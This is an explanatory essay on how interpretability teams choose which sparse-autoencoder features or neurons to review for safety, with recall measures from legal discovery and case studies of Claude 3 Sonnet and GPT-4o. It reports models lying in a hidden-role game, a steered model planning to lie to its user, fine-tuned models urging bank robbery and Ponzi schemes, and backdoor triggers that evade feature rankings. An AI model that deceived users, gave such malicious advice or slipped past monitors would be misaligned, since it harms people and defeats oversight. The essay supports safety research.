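# Choosing Which Model Features People Should Review, and Knowing When to Stop

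## What is being reviewed and what recall measures

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model while it runs. One of its main methods splits the internal activity of a language model (a system that generates text by predicting the next word or word fragment) into units called features. Each feature responds to a recognisable pattern, such as a mention of a particular bridge, an error in computer code or a passage about keeping secrets. Developers inspect features for signs that a model might deceive its users or help with crimes. A single tool can produce millions of features, but people can read only a small share of them, so someone has to choose which to inspect, decide when to stop, and find out what the inspection missed. Lawyers searching company records and medical researchers searching the published literature have long faced the same problem.

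### From activations to features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer represents the token as a list of numbers called activations. In Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, the list has 5,120 entries. A single entry is hard to interpret because it often takes high values in several unrelated contexts. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that the model represents more concepts than the list has entries. It does this by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap slightly. A space of 5,120 dimensions can hold only 5,120 directions at exact right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly at right angles.

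A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to separate these overlapping directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the version that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, applied to Claude 3 Sonnet. Its encoder takes the activations x for one token and computes a number fᵢ for each feature i, with zero in place of any negative result. Its decoder holds a direction dᵢ for each feature and rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum:

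x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant. Training reduces the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty that grows with the fᵢ. The penalty drives most of the fᵢ to zero, and in Anthropic's autoencoders fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. Nobody specifies in advance which concepts the features should stand for, so training produces a numbered list of unnamed directions, and the reviewer has to work out what each one responds to.

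The full list is the autoencoder's dictionary, and researchers set its length before training. The list can be very long because each token uses few features. Anthropic's three dictionaries held about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Longer dictionaries divide concepts more finely, which Templeton and colleagues call feature splitting. They found one feature for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

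Many public dictionaries are much shorter, but there are more of them per model. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes dictionaries of 16,000 or 65,000 features, trained at three places in each layer of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The smallest of those models has 28 layers, so using a 65,000-feature dictionary at each place gives about 5.5 million features. Reviewers can also work with the model's own neurons, though they would still have a very large number to review. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons give as sparse a description as SAE features do.

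### What a reviewer sees

A reviewer starts with a set of texts that activate the feature and looks for what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues show examples from the 20 texts that activate each feature most strongly, with colour marking the strength at each token. The method works best for strong activations. One of Anthropic's features responded almost only to the Golden Gate Bridge when strongly active, but at lower levels it also responded to other bridges and other San Francisco landmarks.

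Most interfaces add a written explanation, such as "misinformation in news contexts". Another language model usually writes it because people cannot interpret millions of features by hand, as *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* points out.

Texts and explanations show what activates a feature. To see how the feature affects the model's output, a researcher can steer the model by adding or subtracting the feature's direction while it runs, or by holding the feature's activation at a chosen value, and then compare the output. When Anthropic's team held the bridge feature at ten times its highest observed value, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. When the team held a secrecy feature at five times its maximum, the model wrote out a plan to lie to the user.

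Most features would not be worth reviewing. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes using features to study safety behaviours in transcripts, such as signs that a model has recognised a test. It also reports that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and that many of the features are "boring" because they track syntax or particular word choices. It gives no count of the interesting features, but these observations suggest they are a small minority.

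### What makes a feature safety-relevant

The easiest test of a feature's relevance is whether the texts that activate it most strongly concern deception, weapons, security holes in code or some other recognised danger. Most of Anthropic's 2024 examples were first identified this way, although the team then steered the model with many of them. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. A feature that responds to betrayal in a novel may play no part in any betrayal by the model.

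*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that the difference matters. Thirty-eight models played a hidden-role game that rewards lying, and every model lied at least once. In a public dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 models, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" mostly stayed inactive on transcripts of the lies. The team also steered more than 100 deception-related features in a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, but the model kept lying. The study is small, and the team calls the results preliminary. Wrong labels would explain the results just as well as a deeper gap between topic and behaviour.

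Under a stricter, causal test, a feature is relevant if changing it changes how often the model does something harmful. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares what activates a feature with what the feature promotes. The two differed in meaning for 70.7% of the 215 features of a small Gemma model that had good descriptions of both. That figure overstates the problem for a reviewer, because in most mismatches the two were still related in topic. For example, texts about tourism activate one feature, and steering it promotes names such as Malibu and Puglia. In about 7% of cases, the researchers could find no connection. One feature responds to the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst". A more worrying one responds to "alone" and promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel", so someone looking for hostile language by topic would miss it.

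Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) reached a similar result with a different method in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They scored random samples of Gemma 2 features on how closely the tokens that activate a feature match the target tokens its direction points to, and on how much steering raises the probability of those target tokens. Features rarely scored high on both. Neither team measured harmful behaviour, only which words became likelier, so these studies don't show how often a feature's topic misleads in the cases that matter for safety.

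Another approach is to look for features that are new. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text (pre-training), then train it further to make it an assistant (fine-tuning). If bad behaviour enters during fine-tuning, the features to inspect are those that differ between the two versions. Finding them is called model diffing, and the results depend on the tool. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined the crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for both versions, with a separate direction in each. A feature looks new if its direction in the earlier version has shrunk to zero. In a small Gemma model, the standard crosscoder marked 3,176 features as new, but most were not. Either the training penalty had erased the earlier direction even though the concept was present, or other features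 had already covered the concept. A crosscoder with a different penalty gave a set with fewer features wrongly marked as new.

Even a perfect list of new features could omit the cause of a problem, because the cause may be a feature the model already had. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on bad advice in a single field. The feature with the strongest control over this behaviour ranked only tenth by increase in activation. It was also present before the fine-tuning, since steering the original GPT-4o along the same direction produced malicious answers.

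Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found a similar result in Qwen2.5-14B, using a small group of directions not taken from an SAE. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. But it also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, so this result alone would be weak evidence. Adding the directions to the untouched model gave better evidence, producing misaligned answers at rates up to 45.4%.

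A review team therefore has to choose its definition before it can count anything. The same list of inspected features might include nearly every feature on the topic of deception but almost none of the features that cause it. The team also has to decide whether to count features or concepts. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes five features for coffee in a single dictionary, although loose labelling may account for some of the overlap. If a dangerous concept were split the same way, a team that found one of the five features would have found the concept but only 20% of its features.

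### Recall, precision, prevalence and elusion

The standard measures come from research on search engines. *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard and Webber, 2013) defines them using a table that compares what a search retrieved with what is relevant. In the example below, which uses invented counts, reviewers inspect all 1,000 features that a ranking marks as probably relevant and leave a million others unreviewed.

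| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Unreviewed | 90 | 999,910 | 1,000,000 |
| Total | 100 | 1,000,900 | 1,001,000 |

Recall is the share of all relevant features that the review found (here 10 of 100, or 10%). Precision is the share of the ranking's picks that were relevant (10 of 1,000, or 1%). Prevalence is the share of the whole dictionary that is relevant (about 0.010%). Elusion is the share of the unreviewed pool that is relevant (90 in a million, or 0.009%).

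The search missed nine out of every ten relevant features, but its elusion was only 0.009% because relevant features were rare to begin with. Had the reviewers found none of them, elusion would still have been only about 0.010%. Oard and Webber note that a search of a document collection can likewise return nothing relevant and still have low elusion.

To get from elusion to recall, one has to multiply elusion by the size of the pool, which gives the number missed, and compare that with the number found:

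recall = found ÷ (found + elusion × pool size)

If 810 of the 1,000 reviewed features had been relevant instead of 10, recall would have been 90%, with the same 90 misses and the same elusion.

Recall in this sense covers only the features in the dictionary. If the autoencoder never learned a feature for a dangerous concept, that concept is not in the table.

### Ranking, stopping and checking

A review involves three decisions, and it can go well on one and badly on another. Ranking sets the order in which people see the items. Stopping determines how far down that order they go. Checking is done after they stop, to estimate what they missed.

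A good ranking does not supply a rule for when to stop reviewing. In a worked example from Oard and Webber, a decent ranking of eight documents puts the relevant ones in first, third and seventh place. Stopping after the third document gives 67% recall and 67% precision. Reading on to the seventh raises recall to 100% but lowers precision to 43%. After three irrelevant documents in a row, in places four to six, a reviewer might reasonably conclude that no relevant ones were left.

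The labels from the top of the list cannot serve as the check either, because they show how many relevant items the ranking found but not how many it missed. Reviewers therefore usually label a validation sample, drawn at random from the pool, and estimate elusion from the result. Elusion is hard to estimate this way when relevant items are rare. In the invented dictionary above, a random sample of 1,000 unreviewed features would contain no relevant feature about 91% of the time, even though 90 remain in the pool.

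Legal discovery is the process by which each side in a civil lawsuit obtains documents from the other. Under US federal rules, the side that holds the documents must make a reasonable and proportionate search, though not a perfect one, and hand over everything relevant to the request except privileged material, such as letters to its lawyers. A court can penalise it for leaving documents out or for burying them in irrelevant ones. Missed documents matter so much here because the requesting side cannot see the collection, and the side searching it may prefer that some stay unfound. Reading everything is seldom practical. In the trials that Oard and Webber cite, reviewers averaged between 20 and 25 documents an hour. At that rate, a million documents would take at least 40,000 hours.

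Systematic reviews in medicine gather all the studies on a question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, and combine their results. Researchers set the criteria for inclusion in advance, run deliberately broad searches, and screen thousands of titles and abstracts to find the few studies that qualify. A missed study can change the answer, especially when the studies that are hard to find differ from the rest, for instance because they found no benefit and appeared in obscure places. Oard and Webber say systematic reviews could also use better high-recall search. Relevant items are less rare in these reviews than in a feature dictionary, though. If 50 of 5,000 records qualify, the prevalence is 1%, a hundred times that of the invented dictionary.

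## Claude 3 Sonnet: what a dictionary of 34 million features covers and leaves out

A recall figure describes a search of one particular collection. A lawyer's documents exist before the search begins, but a feature dictionary comes from a training run, and different settings would have produced a different dictionary. Anthropic has replaced Claude 3 Sonnet many times since its 2024 study of the model, but the study is still a good place to start because Templeton and colleagues tested what their dictionaries had missed.

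### Three dictionaries from one layer

The team trained all three dictionaries on activations from one point in the middle of the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. The training text resembled Claude's pre-training data. It included no images and no conversations between a user and an assistant, although most people use the model through conversation. Some features responded to images and conversations anyway, so the narrow data was less limiting than one might expect.

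The team called a feature dead if it stayed at zero over a sample of 10 million tokens. By that test, 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary were dead, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left about 12 million live features out of 34 million. Skipping the dead features in the largest dictionary would leave reviewers with about two thirds fewer to consider, but they might miss a feature for a rare danger. Such a feature might activate only once in every 100 million tokens, in which case it would appear dead on this test about 90% of the time.

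### Searching for safety-relevant features

Twelve million features were still far too many to read, so the team searched for the ones they wanted. They mainly did this by writing a prompt about a concept and looking at the features that activated most strongly on it. For the last word of "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five included a feature for the bridge itself, one for the word "bridge" in several languages and one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu. On many prompts, the top features responded to syntax or punctuation instead. The team therefore often used a set of prompts, kept the features active on all of them and discarded any also active on contrasting prompts. Sometimes Claude wrote the prompts, for example about AIs pretending to be good. To find a feature for insecure code, the team trained a simple classifier on feature activations from safe and vulnerable programs.

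The researchers also ranked features by attribution, an estimate of how much each one affects the model's choice between two possible next tokens. This ranking can differ sharply from a ranking by activation. In one test, the model had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The feature for his team, the Los Angeles Lakers, had one of the five largest effects on the answer but ranked only 70th by activation. The researchers concede that this example was somewhat cherry-picked.

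These searches found features for biological weapons, scam emails, backdoors in code and people biding their time before a betrayal. Nearly all the searches began with a concept or behaviour someone already had in mind, so they could have found an unanticipated danger only by luck. The paper also doesn't report checking a random sample of the remaining features for safety relevance, so there is no basis for estimating recall.

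### The completeness experiment

The team checked the dictionaries for concepts they knew the model had learned. For each concept, they gave the model a short phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five features with the strongest activation on the final token. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote an explanation of each feature, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. An explanation about mid-century physicists "such as" Feynman would fail, while one that said "especially" Feynman would barely pass.

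Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. The test may have undercounted, since a borough's feature could have ranked just outside the top five or had a poor explanation, but such errors would have to be common to explain a gap of 40 percentage points.

A larger version of the test covered chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts of each. The team chose single words with few other meanings and counted how often each appeared in text resembling the dictionaries' training data. Elements almost always had a feature if they appeared often in that text, but not if they appeared rarely. Larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts. A concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below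 one divided by the number of live features, or roughly once in a million tokens for the smallest dictionary and once in 12 million for the largest. The threshold was similar for all four kinds of concept.

Templeton and colleagues extrapolate from this that a concept found once in a billion tokens, the length of some 7,500 books, would need a dictionary with about a billion live features. Training compute grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. If the autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples to learn each concept, the number of steps must grow along with the dictionary. Going from 12 million live features to a billion, about 83 times as many, would then take about 7,000 times the compute. The team thinks its dictionaries probably contain orders of magnitude fewer features than the model does. Finding the rest, in every layer, would take much more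 compute than training the model did.

Biological weapons come up often enough in text that the dictionary had a feature for them. If a particular technique for making a virus more dangerous came up only once in a billion tokens, even the largest dictionary would probably have no feature for it, whether or not the model knew the technique. This inference goes beyond the evidence, because the experiment covered only the names of ordinary things. It did not test whether how often a behaviour appears, such as deceiving an examiner, predicts whether it has a feature in the same way.

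A dictionary may still represent a concept that has no feature of its own. The team points out that a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state would together be enough to identify New York City. Such combinations help the autoencoder more than they help a reviewer, because if a dangerous concept were present only as a combination of two harmless ones, someone reading features one at a time would have no reason to flag either.

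### Splitting and absorption

Which features a dictionary contains also depends on its size. A larger dictionary can split one feature into several, so the number of relevant features can grow while the model stays the same. This feature splitting can also remove the general feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation as a whole. The model may still rely on the broader category.

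*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that making a dictionary larger does not turn it into a complete list of basic concepts. Leask and colleagues moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a technique they call stitching, and found that the smaller one had been incomplete. They also trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a large dictionary and found that many of its features were combinations of features from a smaller dictionary, so they were not basic units. Leask and colleagues suggest that researchers either look for basic units by some other method or choose whichever dictionary size suits the task.

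Feature absorption is harder to notice. It arises when one concept implies another, as India implies Asia. Training penalizes an autoencoder for every active feature, so on a text about India, activating one feature that carries both meanings incurs a smaller penalty than activating two. Training therefore tends to produce a feature for India and a feature for Asia-except-India. The second looks like an ordinary Asia feature because the texts that activate it most strongly are all about Asia, and the reviewer does not see the texts on which it should have activated but did not.

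Researchers usually measure absorption with spelling, where the right answer is never in doubt. As *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains, they train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's raw activations, to recognise words that begin with S. They collect the words the probe gets right but the main S feature misses, and check whether another feature covers them instead. In an example from *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), the main feature misses three words in ten and other features cover all three, so the absorption score is 30%. Scores are higher in autoencoders that allow fewer active features per token.

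Suppose a reviewer finds the most obvious feature for lying and the company uses it to monitor the model. If a more specific feature has absorbed lies about money, the monitor will miss them, even though the company thinks it covers them.

Researchers can't measure how often features in a real model miss their concepts in general, because no one has a true list of the model's concepts. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) instead generates artificial activations from 16,384 known features, so researchers can compute precision and recall for every feature an autoencoder learns. The closest substitute with real models is to use one in which researchers have planted a known answer.

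### What the dictionary fails to reconstruct

An autoencoder's reconstruction is only approximate. Anthropic's three dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so a reviewer could not find up to 35% of it by reading features. Variance measures the size of a signal, and a small signal may matter more to the model's behaviour than a large one, so the unexplained variance is not a measure of how many concepts were missing.

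A better test is whether the missing part contains anything a safety team would want. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this for harmful intent, meaning prompts in which the user wants help to do harm. They trained linear probes on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and tested them on data not used in training, including new jailbreaks (wordings designed to get round a model's safety training). A probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, but a probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of them was significantly worse, so the autoencoder had discarded information about harmful intent.

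Individual features did worse still. None could separate the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, even in the training data. A probe that combined about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the raw-activation probe on the new data. Smith and colleagues leave open whether the autoencoder failed to learn the concept of harmful intent or the model has no single such concept for it to learn. In either case, a reviewer who read the whole dictionary would have missed a direction in the model's activations that identified harmful requests almost perfectly.

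### Training a dictionary on one domain

Part of the trouble was that the original Gemma dictionaries had not been trained on the model's own replies in conversation. Smith and colleagues closed about half of the gap to the raw-activation probe by training the dictionaries further on conversations. This supports choosing a domain that matters, such as virology or computer security, and training a dictionary on text from that domain, which takes less work than trying to find every feature.

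The frequency threshold explains why training a dictionary on specialist text could work. A technique that comes up once in a billion tokens of web text might come up once in 100,000 tokens of specialist papers. If the threshold depends on the autoencoder's training data, a dictionary trained on those papers with about 100,000 live features would have a 50% chance of including the technique. A variant of the method keeps a general dictionary for common concepts and trains a small second one on whatever the first fails to reconstruct in the specialist text, so the second doesn't waste features on grammar.

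Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether Claude's pre-training data or the autoencoders' training data determined the threshold, because the two were so similar. If the pre-training data did, a concept that is rare in it may be hard to extract whatever text the autoencoder is trained on. The DeepMind results are another reason not to expect too much from changing the autoencoder's training data. Adding the prompts used to train the team's harmful-intent probes made no significant difference.

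Someone also has to choose the domain and find the text. That is feasible for virology, which has a large literature, although some of it is sensitive. Finding text is much harder when the domain is models deceiving their developers, because there are few real examples and invented ones may not resemble what a model would do. A domain dictionary improves coverage of the dangers its makers had in mind but helps little with others, so a company using these dictionaries would also need a way to look for dangers it had not anticipated.

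### Reviewing neurons instead

Dictionaries became popular because neurons, the individual units in the layers that process each token separately (MLP layers), seemed unreadable. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues compared random samples of features and neurons and found the features much easier to interpret. Several researchers reopened the question in late 2026. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the earlier conclusion came from weak tools and older models. Preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B at Goodfire, an interpretability company, suggested that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and between 2% and 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata treats these numbers as a rough guide because they depend on how many weak activations are included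 and what counts as a single job.

Two studies in November gave firmer evidence. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised sub-networks of another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of the neurons, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates for both a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds the name "John" each time. Its automatic description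 does not mention John, so people reviewing neurons would need to see their outputs as well as the texts that activate them.

Neurons have a clear advantage for measuring recall because the list of them is fixed and complete. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, about 459,000 in all, and which neurons exist doesn't depend on a training run. Neurons also have practical uses. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that they helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

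But listing every neuron does not list every concept. Shone and Dunlap also found that facts are spread over many neurons, and that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them. Reviewers may also have more neurons to check in larger models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. A list of MLP neurons also leaves out the attention layers, which move information between tokens. Finally, any description of a neuron is based on some set of texts, while safety reviewers worry most about unfamiliar situations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters,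 2026) raises this concern about the Goodfire results.

### Recall over the dictionary and recall over the model

With a dictionary, the share of the model's relevant concepts that a review finds is the product of two numbers:

recall over the model = recall over the dictionary × coverage

Here, recall is the share of relevant concepts in the dictionary that reviewers found, and coverage is the share of all the model's relevant concepts that have a feature in the dictionary. About 60% of the boroughs have a feature in Anthropic's largest dictionary, so a perfect review would have found about 60% of the boroughs, and a review that found 90% of the borough features would have found about 54%. A court that asks for a recall estimate usually assumes that the document collection is complete, which is equivalent to assuming 100% coverage.

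Templeton and colleagues could measure coverage of the boroughs because London publishes a list of them. No such list exists for the ways a model might deceive people, and they say they have no estimate of how many features Claude 3 Sonnet contains and don't know how they could tell they had found them all. A safety team could run the same completeness test on a list of dangers it already knows about, but this would measure coverage only of that list. Reviewers who found every relevant feature in the dictionary would still miss any that the model has but the dictionary lacks.

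## GPT-4o: ranking two million features to explain misaligned behaviour

Anthropic's team mostly began with a concept and looked for its features. At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues began with misaligned models and ranked features by how much more active each had become, so they could find features nobody had thought to look for. They were studying emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns to do one narrow task badly, such as writing insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a version of GPT-4o trained to give wrong car maintenance advice was asked for quick ways to make money, and suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

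### From 2.1 million features to ten

The team generated about 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. They also fine-tuned copies on secure or insecure code. Each copy then answered 44 questions that might bring out bad behaviour, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model marked answers as misaligned if they showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. The original GPT-4o scored 0% for misalignment. Copies trained on wrong answers in maths, science, health or car maintenance scored between 56% and 71%, and the copy trained on insecure code scored 20%.

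To find out what had changed inside the models, the team used a dictionary of 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of the base model from which OpenAI made GPT-4o. They compared the original GPT-4o with nine misaligned copies, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code. Each feature i got a score:

sᵢ = average over the nine copies of (mean fᵢ in the copy − mean fᵢ in GPT-4o)

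Here fᵢ is the feature's activation, and each mean covers all the tokens of the test conversations except the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions. This ranking takes little compute, because running the models on the 44 questions gives every feature's activations at once. But a high score shows only that a feature became more active, which may be a side effect of the fine-tuning unrelated to the malice.

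The team therefore used steering as a second filter. They kept the 1,000 features with the highest scores, about one in every 2,100, and steered GPT-4o with each of them at a fixed strength. They then took the 40 that produced the most misalignment, tried 15 strengths for each, and chose the highest strength that left no more than 10% of the answers incoherent. This left ten features, which they interpreted by reading the texts that activated each one most strongly.

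| Feature | Rank on the test questions | Rank on the fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers when steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 | 57% |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 | 43% |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 | 38% |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 | 23% |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 | 15% |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | outside top 1,000 | 9% |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 | 8% |
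| Understatement | 249 | 322 | 7% |
| Scathing review | 269 | 316 | 6% |
| First-person narrative | 573 | outside top 1,000 | 6% |

The toxic persona feature activates most strongly on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as German airmen joking about the mansions and crowds they had fired on. In conversations with an assistant, it activates on jailbreaks in which the user asks the model to play a character without rules. Adding the feature's direction to GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comic-book villain almost as often as fine-tuning on bad advice did. Subtracting it made the misaligned copies behave better. According to OpenAI, this almost completely suppressed misalignment in the copy trained on insecure code but was less effective in the copy trained on bad legal advice.

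The increase in the feature's activation also separated all the misaligned copies from all the aligned ones. Its activation rose when as little as 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while misaligned answers appeared in the tests only when the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

The activation ranking put the four features with the strongest effects in the first 100. The other six ranked between 249 and 573, so a team that stopped at 100 would have missed them. Their effects were weaker, but a feature that makes 15% of a model's answers malicious would interest most safety teams. The team's own cut-off at 1,000 may also have missed relevant features. The steering filter could have lost some too, because it used a fixed strength, and a feature that needed an unusual strength might have done badly.

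The activation ranking also relied on 44 questions from earlier research on the same behaviour, and an auditor may not have such questions. Wang and colleagues therefore ranked the features again using 100 random examples from each fine-tuning dataset. The four strongest features stayed in the top 100. Two of the ten fell out of the top 1,000, so a team using this ranking and the same cut-off would never have steered with them. Steering would also have been a problem, because it can identify harmful features only if someone knows which behaviour to measure.

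### The features that became less active

When features are sorted by increase in activation, those whose activation fell most are at the bottom of the list. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) reports that the company added each of the bottom 1,000 features back to the misaligned models, and several restored good behaviour.

The feature that best restored good behaviour ranked last of the 2.1 million, meaning its activation had fallen most. Adding it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model and kept incoherent answers below 1%, whereas all the other features that restored good behaviour increased incoherence. In ordinary web text, it activates on instructional and consumer advice. In conversations, it is more active than any other feature on the last token of the marker that opens the assistant's reply. OpenAI calls it the assistant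 persona feature. Many of the other features that restored good behaviour also related to giving advice or answering questions.

The second filter would probably have excluded many of these features even if the first had let them through. Wang and colleagues had mainly looked for features that made GPT-4o misbehave when added. The equivalent test for the assistant features is to subtract them, but subtracting many of the best ones caused little misalignment. OpenAI concludes that these features protect against misalignment, while the persona features drive it. A review limited to features that can cause harm would leave out the protective ones, although a developer would want to know if fine-tuning had weakened them.

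The cut-off at 1,000 looks even more arbitrary at the bottom of the list. Counting up from the last place, the ten most effective features ranked 1, 66, 75, 135, 249, 278, 348, 505, 860 and 950. Two of the ten were close to the limit, so there is little reason to think that the useful features had run out by place 1,000.

### Ranking by attribution

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) acknowledge that the two-step method may miss the features that matter most, because a feature that causes the behaviour can change much less than features that do not. They tried ranking features by attribution, the estimate of causal effect that Anthropic had used on Claude 3 Sonnet. Attribution requires only one model, as long as that model sometimes misbehaves.

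They start with a prompt and a bad completion that the model gave to it. The aim is to work out how much less likely the completion would become if the part of the prompt's activations that lies along a feature's direction went back to its average value. An exact answer would take a separate run of the model for each feature, which is too expensive for two million of them. An approximation needs only the gradient g, which describes how small changes in the activations x affect the loss (the loss is lower when the model finds the completion more likely):

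attribution of feature i ≈ −(g · dᵢ) × ((x − x̄) · dᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the feature's direction and x̄ is the average of the activations over many prompts. The first factor, with its minus sign, is large if pushing the activations along dᵢ would make the completion much more likely. The second is large if the activations on this prompt already lie further along dᵢ than usual. The researchers average the result over the tokens of the prompt, subtract the same quantity for a good completion of the same prompt, and average the difference over many such pairs. The approximation is poor if the gradient changes much between the actual activation and the average one.

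The researchers tested the method on a model that had become misaligned after training on wrong health information, using 35 pairs of completions. They steered with each of the top 100 features by attribution and the top 100 by activation change. More of the features chosen by attribution than by activation change could increase or reduce misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The result was the same, using 148 pairs, for a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have.

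One feature ranked first by attribution and had the strongest steering effect in both experiments. It responds to heated political argument, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the provocative feature. Adding it to a well-behaved model increased misalignment by 53% (presumably percentage points, since that model had shown no misalignment) and undesirable endorsement by 40%. Its description doesn't match any of the ten features in the original study. This doesn't prove that the activation ranking missed it, because the models were different and the feature may also have ranked high by activation change.

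The experiments compare only the precision of the two lists. The overlap between the lists would give a better idea of recall. Suppose each list contained 30 features that can steer the model, and 15 were on both. Attribution would then have found half of the steering features on the activation list. If it also found half of all steering features, there would be about 60 in total, and the two lists together would contain 45 of them. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by checking how many of the animals in a second catch they had already marked in the first. The estimate is too low if both methods favour the same features, as these two probably do, because a feature has to be active to rank high on either list.

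Attribution can miss dangerous features too. Dupre la Tour and Mossing say it is best at finding the features that did cause a completion, as opposed to all those that could. A feature that is no more active than usual on the chosen prompts scores near zero, however dangerous it might be elsewhere. If a model misbehaves only when it sees a secret trigger phrase, and none of the prompts contains it, the feature that responds to it will rank low. Steering might still reveal what such a feature can do, but only if some ranking selects it first.

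### Replications on open-weight models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, applied the activation method to four open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The dictionaries had 131,000 or 262,000 features per layer. The researchers compared each misaligned model with a copy trained on good advice in the same field (medicine, law or computer security), whereas Wang and colleagues had used the original model for comparison. A feature that became more active only because the training was about medicine would rise in both copies and cancel out. In each field, they kept the 200 most amplified and 200 most suppressed features.

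Steering with all of these would have taken too long. One run, with a single feature at a single strength, took between 40 and 90 minutes on the three smaller models and three to five hours on the largest. At three to five hours per run, trying all 262,000 features of a Gemma 3 dictionary at one strength would take one GPU 90 to 150 years. The researchers instead read the automatic explanations and chose about 30 features per model that seemed relevant.

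Of the 126 chosen features, 25 made a well-behaved model misbehave. Nine were in Gemma 3, seven in Gemma 2, five in Qwen and four in Llama. The strongest, a Gemma 3 feature for jailbreaks in which the user asks for an evil or uncensored assistant, resembles the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o. Steering with the Gemma 3 feature made 62% of the answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. An earlier replication found three of the four Llama features by a somewhat different method, which suggests the results don't depend too heavily on one team's choices.

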